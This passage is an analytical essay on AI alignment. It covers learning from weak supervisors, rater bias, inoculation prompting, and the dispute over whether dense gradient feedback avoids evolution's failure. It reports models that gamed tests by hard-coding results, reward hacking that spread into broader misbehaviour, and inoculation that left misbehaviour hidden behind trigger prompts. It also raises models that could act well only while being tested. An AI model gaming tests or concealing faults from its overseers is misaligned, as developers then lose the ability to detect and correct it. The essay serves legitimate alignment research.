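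The same study shows why selecting a value may not be simple. The researchers trained copies of each model on one value at a time, then tested how this changed the model's choices involving other values. The similarity between written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal representations predicted this much better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. So feedback about one value also affects others, and a developer can't tell which ones from the written descriptions. The high agreement between models also doesn't show that their shared picture of values is accurate, since they learned from similar text.

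### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation test directly whether prior knowledge can make up for poor feedback. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the usual set-up. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, have it label new questions, and train a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compare the large model with its supervisor and with a copy of itself trained on correct answers:

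performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (copy trained on correct answers − supervisor)

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor got 83.8% of science questions right, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on correct answers got 93.4%. If the larger model reached 88.6% when trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it would recover half the gap between those two scores.

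A student can outperform its supervisor because it combines the information in the labels with what it learned in pretraining. If the supervisor is right 84% of the time, "the correct answer" fits the supervisor's labels fairly well, and it may be the simplest concept the student has that does.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested hundreds of checkpoints from language model pretraining and found that the ability to outperform a weak supervisor appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. They also prove, for a simplified model, that if pretraining brings a student close enough to a good solution, the student first improves and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. Prior knowledge can therefore correct much of the random error in the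 labels, but the systematic error still limits the result.

A student can also do worse than its supervisor when the supervisor labels data unlike what it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested this on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs degraded by blurring and other corruptions, and the student did worse in 11 of 19 cases. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reduces the student's dependence on bad labels. It uses a classifier to estimate which questions the student can already answer, then trains the student on its own answers to those questions and on smoothed supervisor labels for the rest. This improved results, but the method relies on the student's own answers without anyone checking them.

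These experiments also have an easier target than alignment does. The concept of a correct answer to a science question appears many times in a language model's training data, and the researchers can use an answer key to check whether training selected that concept.

### Selecting the rater instead of the goal

The process that produced the labels always fits them at least as well as the intended goal does, which is the worry behind the dispute over biased ratings. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth hopes that the data will be good enough to direct the system to its existing concept of human values, but too noisy for it to work out the details of the rating process. He warns that there may be no amount of data that meets both conditions.

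We can estimate the size of this window with the first section's example, which is also the first row of the table below. The labels match the goal in 74% of cases and the rater's judgement in 90%, so each label favours the rater explanation by 0.36 bits on average. Suppose the learner already has a concept of the goal, and describing the rater's particular mistakes takes 20 extra bits. An ideal learner that weighs fit against simplicity would prefer the goal explanation for the first 56 labels and the rater explanation after that.

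| Judgement matches goal | Label matches judgement | Labels before the rater explanation wins | Bits they carry about the goal, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 56 | 10 |
| 80% | 60% | about 1,070 | 11 |
| 95% | 90% | about 170 | 72 |

Noisier labels widen the window from 56 labels to about 1,070, but each label then carries so much less information about the goal that the total hardly changes. Better judgement raises the total far more. If selecting the goal from a million concepts takes 20 bits, only the rater with 95% accurate judgement provides that many within the window. Wentworth is right that noise can hide the rating process, but on these numbers it hides the goal nearly as much.

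The window also grows with the complexity of the rater's mistakes. If those mistakes took 1,000 bits to describe, the labels in the first row could carry up to 480 bits about the goal before the learner switched to the rater explanation. So it matters whether Yudkowsky is right that raters' errors can be described compactly. A learner would pick up a simple bias towards confident answers early, but would take much longer to learn a thousand unrelated blind spots.

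Real training doesn't weigh fit against simplicity in this exact way, and a network can learn some of both concepts. Wentworth also expects problems if developers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well. This selects for seeming to behave well, and nothing in the process detects which systems actually do.

### The same answers under different instructions

If a model's prior knowledge affects what it learns from feedback, a developer might change what the model learns without changing the feedback. Inoculation prompting is an attempt to do this. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) take training examples that show a bad habit and add to each prompt an instruction to show that habit, leaving the answers unchanged. After training, they remove the instruction and test the model on ordinary prompts.

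In one test, Qwen-2-7B was trained on programming problems where every answer cheated by hard-coding the result of the visible test. Without an added instruction, the model learned to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the given test, it cheated less and wrote correct programs more often. Under two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, although the training data contained no honest solutions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

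A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that on ordinary prompts, a model with a habit of cheating would hard-code the result 90% of the time, and an honest but obedient model would do so 5% of the time. Each cheating answer then gives log₂(0.90 ÷ 0.05), or 4.2 bits, of evidence for the habit. If the prompt asks for cheating, both models would cheat 90% of the time, so the same answer gives no evidence. Similarly, training on a cheating answer changes the model little when the instruction already makes that answer probable.

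This fits another of their results, that instructions which made the untrained model misbehave more also tended to protect it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, with Qwen-2-7B, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, so this method of choosing an instruction failed, although some instructions still worked. Small changes in wording can matter too. An instruction to "behave as if" a user's solution is correct reduced sycophancy, but "respond as if" was much less effective. Developers also have to know about the bad habit beforehand. In addition, two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

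Wichers and colleagues tested only imitation of finished answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Anthropic tried the method in the reinforcement learning it uses for its production models. Models that learned to hack their rewards on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When Anthropic told models during training that reward hacking was allowed, emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has since begun using the method to train its Claude models.

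MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. On their account, rewarding an illicit hack strengthens all of that conduct, while rewarding a permitted hack doesn't. The reward carries the same information about whether the program passed its tests in both cases, but its effect on the model's other behavior depends on how the model interprets the hack. The comparison is less controlled than Wichers and colleagues' because the models wrote their attempts under the changed instructions, so the attempts may have differed as well as how the models interpreted them.

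Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can hide misbehaviour without removing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every prompt. This prevented misbehaviour on ordinary test questions, but the models sometimes misbehaved when given an innocent instruction, such as one to be truthful. Such instructions did not have this effect on models trained on secure code. In another experiment, an instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction also brought back the behaviour that inoculation was meant to suppress.

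An earlier experiment shows the same weakness. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes, and found no emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and found that 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the test questions were wrapped in an educational request, compared with almost none without it. The models had learned to misbehave, but almost only when the prompt included such a request.

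Production training may be less vulnerable. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, the share of misaligned answers under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 also learned from written reasoning, the share was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Anthropic's training has both features, which may explain part of its success. But Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, and they note that Anthropic's safety training on chat-like prompts left up to 70% of the misalignment on some agentic tests. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation instruction as an accidental trigger and examines a possible remedy, training the model to give the same well-behaved answers with the instruction as without it.

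Developers can also change how a model interprets bad examples before it sees any. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds the inoculation during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model's rate of misaligned answers on unfamiliar kinds of question was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model without the inoculation. Midtraining that focused on other kinds of unsafe behaviour also helped. A rate of 0.17 is still far from safe, and ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on unfamiliar kinds of question and better on familiar ones. But the difference between the two models came from what they had learned before fine-tuning, so a count of the bits in the fine-tuning data could not have predicted it.

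## Does dense feedback make alignment easier than evolution suggests?

Pessimists about alignment often point to natural selection, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. Selection favours genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or through relatives, yet it produced people who use contraception. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects AI training to go similarly. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicts that trained minds will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways", much as people like ice cream frozen but not melted.

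Optimists reply that selection was a crude training method. It worked through a small genome and got little more than one result from each lifetime. Gradient training can adjust every parameter of a network after every batch of examples. If sparse, indirect feedback explains why people don't pursue genetic fitness, then dense, direct feedback should instil goals more reliably.

Some versions of this reply rest on how much an AI system can store, some on how finely training adjusts it, and some on developers' freedom to choose and correct the training signal. Storage and fine adjustment affect how much a system can learn, but of the three, only choosing and correcting the signal can determine what the learned information is about.

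### Did selection fail?

Not everybody accepts the pessimists' premise that reproductive fitness was a target humans missed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence enormously increased reproductive success. It adds that if intelligent species often drifted away from reproducing, we should find traces of some that died out that way, such as ruined cities built by prehistoric relatives of the elephant. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that fitness was never the target, and concludes that, as far as the analogy holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them to do.

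More than eight billion people are alive, so humans are clearly successful at reproducing, which is what natural selection favors. But few people want as many descendants as possible, and that matters for predicting their behavior. Someone who wants sex or companionship may have fewer children once contraception is available, while someone who wanted descendants above all would not. Humans therefore show that a system can score well for a long time without valuing the score. This may even be welcome in AI training, because designers rarely want a model to value its reward for its own sake.

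### Storage space

One version of the optimists' argument, which circulates on LessWrong, compares the size of the human genome with that of a reward model. The genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A reward model with 25 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes. According to this argument, the genome could encode only crude rules such as "sweet foods are good", while a reward model can encode the full complexity of human values.

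Yudkowsky and Soares accept the contrast in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book. They say that selection could add only a handful of bits to the human genome per generation. In a simple model where one child in four survives to have children, selection supplies at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per generation. Over the roughly 15,000 generations since *Homo sapiens* appeared, that is at most 30,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes. The exact limit depends on how one models sexual reproduction.

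However, storage space is only an upper limit on information about the objective. A reward model of 100 gigabytes has room for 800 billion bits. If developers train it on 100,000 preference labels, the labels add at most 100,000 bits about what the designers want, which would fill one eight-millionth of the space. Any other information in the model about human values comes from pretraining, and doubling the model's size would not make the labels more informative.

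A larger model can still make better use of the same labels, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but the labels in those experiments contained no systematic error for it to learn.

Capacity also removes one obstacle that selection faced. Quintin Pope, a critic of the evolution analogy, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that nobody can value genetic fitness without having the concept. Our ancestors never developed it, so selection could not favour those who valued it. A language model can have a concept of human values before feedback training starts. This is probably the best part of the capacity argument, but a model can have this concept without being motivated by it, just as, in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, it can predict what drunk people will write without becoming drunk.

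They also reverse the capacity argument. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but their genes could not store a complete guide to lying. Making people really care about their friends was a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, depends less on this shortcut because a network can store huge numbers of conversational patterns. For example, suppose a general habit of honesty takes 50 bits to encode and each profitable exception takes another 50. A learner with 100 bits to spare can store the habit and one exception, while a learner with a billion bits can store the habit and millions of exceptions.

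Pope replies that gradient descent also has strong simplicity biases, and that he would not expect either method to find simpler solutions than the other if both trained the same network. This weakens the prediction that training will fill a model with exceptions. But where the feedback rewards an exception, a larger model has more capacity to learn it.

### Updates to every parameter

The granularity version concerns how directly training acts on behaviour. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that selection can influence motives only through the genome, which contains none of what an organism learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, controls every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They say this makes the relationship between training data and behaviour much closer and more predictable.

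In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) describes evolution and learning within a lifetime as working at different levels. A person's genome is roughly like an AI model's training code. It specifies the brain's layout, its learning rules and the circuits that reward experiences such as tasting sugar. The connections between brain cells, like a network's parameters, then store what the person learns. Selection barely affects these connections, and what they store is lost at death unless people have passed it on through culture. Pope conservatively estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which selection takes a single step.

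On this account, each person's brain learns afresh, in a world with ice cream, from reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. People who eat ice cream get the reward and come to want more, so their fondness for it is not a case of a system behaving one way in training and another way afterwards. Pope's lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He adds that this isn't easy, because modern training often uses learned reward functions whose exact shape the developers don't know.

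That is a large concession, because developers can follow Pope's advice only if the reward is higher for good actions than for bad ones, and designing such a reward requires information about the intended objective. Finer updates help the model learn the reward more faithfully, but they don't improve the reward itself.

The same point follows from the formula for a parameter update, in which a pass-or-fail verdict only selects between two possible updates, however many parameters they change. Gradient descent adds efficient computation. In a network with a million parameters, a small random mutation is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it typically changes the score by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size, and half of all such mutations lower the score. Gradient descent therefore raises the score far faster than mutation and selection would, but both methods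 optimize the same score.

Barnett and colleagues consider human learning a better comparison than evolution. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in their words "you do get what you train for". Buckman disputes the comparison in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, because language models need several orders of magnitude more text than people do, and training them on one skill can ruin another, which rarely happens to people. But even if human learning is the better comparison, the lending example shows only that people absorb what their surroundings teach. A child who grows up with a cruel custom will probably accept it too. Similarly, a model's behaviour can follow the training signal very predictably even when that signal departs from what the designers want.

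Pope and Nora Belrose take the argument about granularity further in *AI is easy to control*. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would make such planning less likely in future, because training could put the circuitry behind the plan to better use (quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*). They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

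Training tends to remove a murder plot from a model if the plot lowers the model's reward, either by making its answers worse or by using parameters that could earn more reward. But if changing the circuitry behind the plot would not alter any output in training, the gradient will not push to change it. The same pressure would also remove a moral scruple that lowered the reward. Whether training is more likely to remove the plot than the scruple depends only on how well the reward measures what the designers intended.

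Pope concludes that we can learn nothing useful from evolution about how AI will develop, because the mechanisms differ. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history doesn't rule out every inference from evolution, and that such a strict standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. The mechanism Pope describes is a good reason not to use the human outcome to estimate how often AI training will fail, but that outcome is still an example of optimisation for one thing producing minds that want another.

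### Breeding for the wanted behaviour

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to selective breeding because developers can choose the data, watch what the model does and correct the reward. A breeder still works through genes but decides which animals have young and what conditions they live in. Natural selection had no designer to notice that people were using contraception and change the rules.

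Dog domestication is a reassuring precedent for alignment. After some ten thousand years alongside people, dogs release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. They also have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. If breeders achieved this by selecting on the genome, which conveys little information, developers using gradient descent should be able to do better.

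The dog-breeding analogy also shows the limits of choosing the signal. Breeders who selected for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A dog's affection also doesn't show what it would do with much greater power. Even the analogy's defenders imagine superintelligent dogs replacing humanity with ideal owners who would love them and play with them more than real people do.

Unlike capacity and granularity, the choice of signal can add information about the objective. When someone judges a model's behaviour against what the designers want, that judgement doesn't depend only on the old labels, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits the result to the information in those labels. Even a few bits can be valuable. When researchers reversed Arena votes against refusals, they mainly added one fact, that these votes were wrong about safety, and this greatly improved the reward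 model's safety score.

It also helps that developers can correct a model faster than a breeder can change a population. If testers find that a model deletes files it should leave alone, developers can add examples of the right behaviour and retrain it. A breeder might wait dozens of generations for suitable mutations to spread, and those mutations would compete with others the breeder also wanted. Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI repeatedly released models, saw problems and patched them.

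All this depends on somebody noticing the error. Suppose a model has 100 faults and the developer's tests can detect 90 of them. In each round, the developer finds and repairs 30% of the remaining detectable faults. After ten rounds only two or three of these are left, and after twenty almost none, but the ten undetectable faults all remain. A faster cycle reaches this point sooner but doesn't fix those ten. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o had this problem, because it measured approval in much the same way as the reward did.

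Access to a model's parameters might reveal faults that its behaviour hides. But in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares sees a huge gap between having the parameters and understanding what goes on in them. The slow progress of research towards that understanding makes him less hopeful.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that although developers can test and repair a weak AI, their methods must already work when an AI first becomes able to defeat any attempt to correct it. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long range between powerless and unstoppable. They compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. Such a range would give developers more rounds of correction. Those rounds would help only if the faults showed up in that range, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might not show them.

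### Direct but sparse, indirect but dense

Unlike most AI training, natural selection had the advantage of acting directly on survival and reproduction, with no rater or reward model in between. Suppose a gene variant raises a child's chance of surviving to have children from 25% to 25.25%. One child's fate then gives only about six millionths of a bit of information about which variant is better, because luck decides almost everything. But that luck mostly averages out across many children. Among half a million children with each variant, the better variant will have more survivors 99.8% of the time.

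A preference label from the first section's example carries 0.17 bits about the goal, nearly 30,000 times as much as one child's fate. Labels are therefore useful at once, but if all the raters share one judgement, confidence stops rising at 80% however many labels they supply. Children's fates provide almost no information in small numbers but eventually become a very reliable signal as they accumulate.

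Natural selection acted directly on reproductive success, but only under the conditions of the time, so it could favour a craving for sugar long before sugar became cheap. People are indifferent to genetic fitness because genes shape motives only indirectly, our ancestors had no concept of it, and the environment changed, not because a biased rater misjudged who had children. An AI model could avoid all three problems and still go wrong by accurately learning a mistaken reward.

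The best argument for dense feedback is that it handles some common problems well. More labels average out random error. Separate judgements on each step can show where an attempt went wrong. Frequent results let developers notice a bad reward after hours of training instead of months, which had no equivalent in human evolution.

The best reply is that dense feedback also makes a model fit a flawed proxy faster. In Gernitis's project, accuracy collapsed when the model received a reward for every line, but not when it received a single reward per attempt. The way the algorithm summed the line rewards partly caused the collapse, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of density, but having more reward values per attempt clearly didn't protect the model.

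### The missing premise

We can state what the argument needs by comparing the intended objective with a rival goal that the model might learn instead. Let L be the intended objective's head start in bits, which depends on what the model already knows and which goal is simpler for it to learn. Let D be the average evidence, also in bits, that one feedback value gives for the intended objective over the rival:

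D = average of log₂ [p(feedback | intended objective) ÷ p(feedback | rival)]

The average runs over the feedback that training actually delivers. If the values are independent, the balance after n of them is, on average:

L + n × D

Dense feedback increases n. Whether this helps depends on the sign of D, as three examples show.

| Errors in the labels | Rival goal | D per label |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 26% of labels | a rule that disagrees with the goal on a tenth of pairs | +0.07 |
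| None | earning high ratings | 0 |
| Shared mistakes plus slips, as in the first section | satisfying the raters' judgement | −0.36 |

With random errors, an ideal learner would prefer the intended objective after about 280 labels, even if the rival started 20 bits ahead. More frequent labels would get it there sooner. With shared mistakes, the learner would come to prefer the rival after 56 labels, even if the intended objective started 20 bits ahead, as in the previous section. Those 56 labels take eight weeks at one a day and less than an hour and a half at 1,000 a day.

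The optimists' argument is therefore missing the premise that D is positive against every rival goal the model could plausibly learn, and stays positive as training changes the model's outputs. The argument would be valid with this premise and a training method that makes reasonable use of the evidence. Capacity affects which goals a model can represent, and granularity affects how efficiently training uses the evidence, but neither determines the sign of D. A developer can change that sign by finding and correcting a bias.

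When D is zero, as when a kind model and an approval-seeking one would give the same friendly answers, even a million of those answers don't change the odds between them. Much of the dispute between Barnett and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares concerns this case. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly answers reveal little about a model's motives, because training would have produced such answers under many different goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make a coworker's homemade cookies evidence of a plot to poison the office. With D at zero, the disagreement is about L. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most goals that lead to friendly role-play to turn out badly if a powerful AI pursues them. But counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training tends to produce, and nobody has measured L for motives like these.

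We can learn little about either number from the human case. If Pope is right that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, their brains could not have learned to value it, however much feedback they received. That is a reason to doubt that AI models will fail in the same way, but it isn't evidence that their feedback favours the intended objective over the alternatives.
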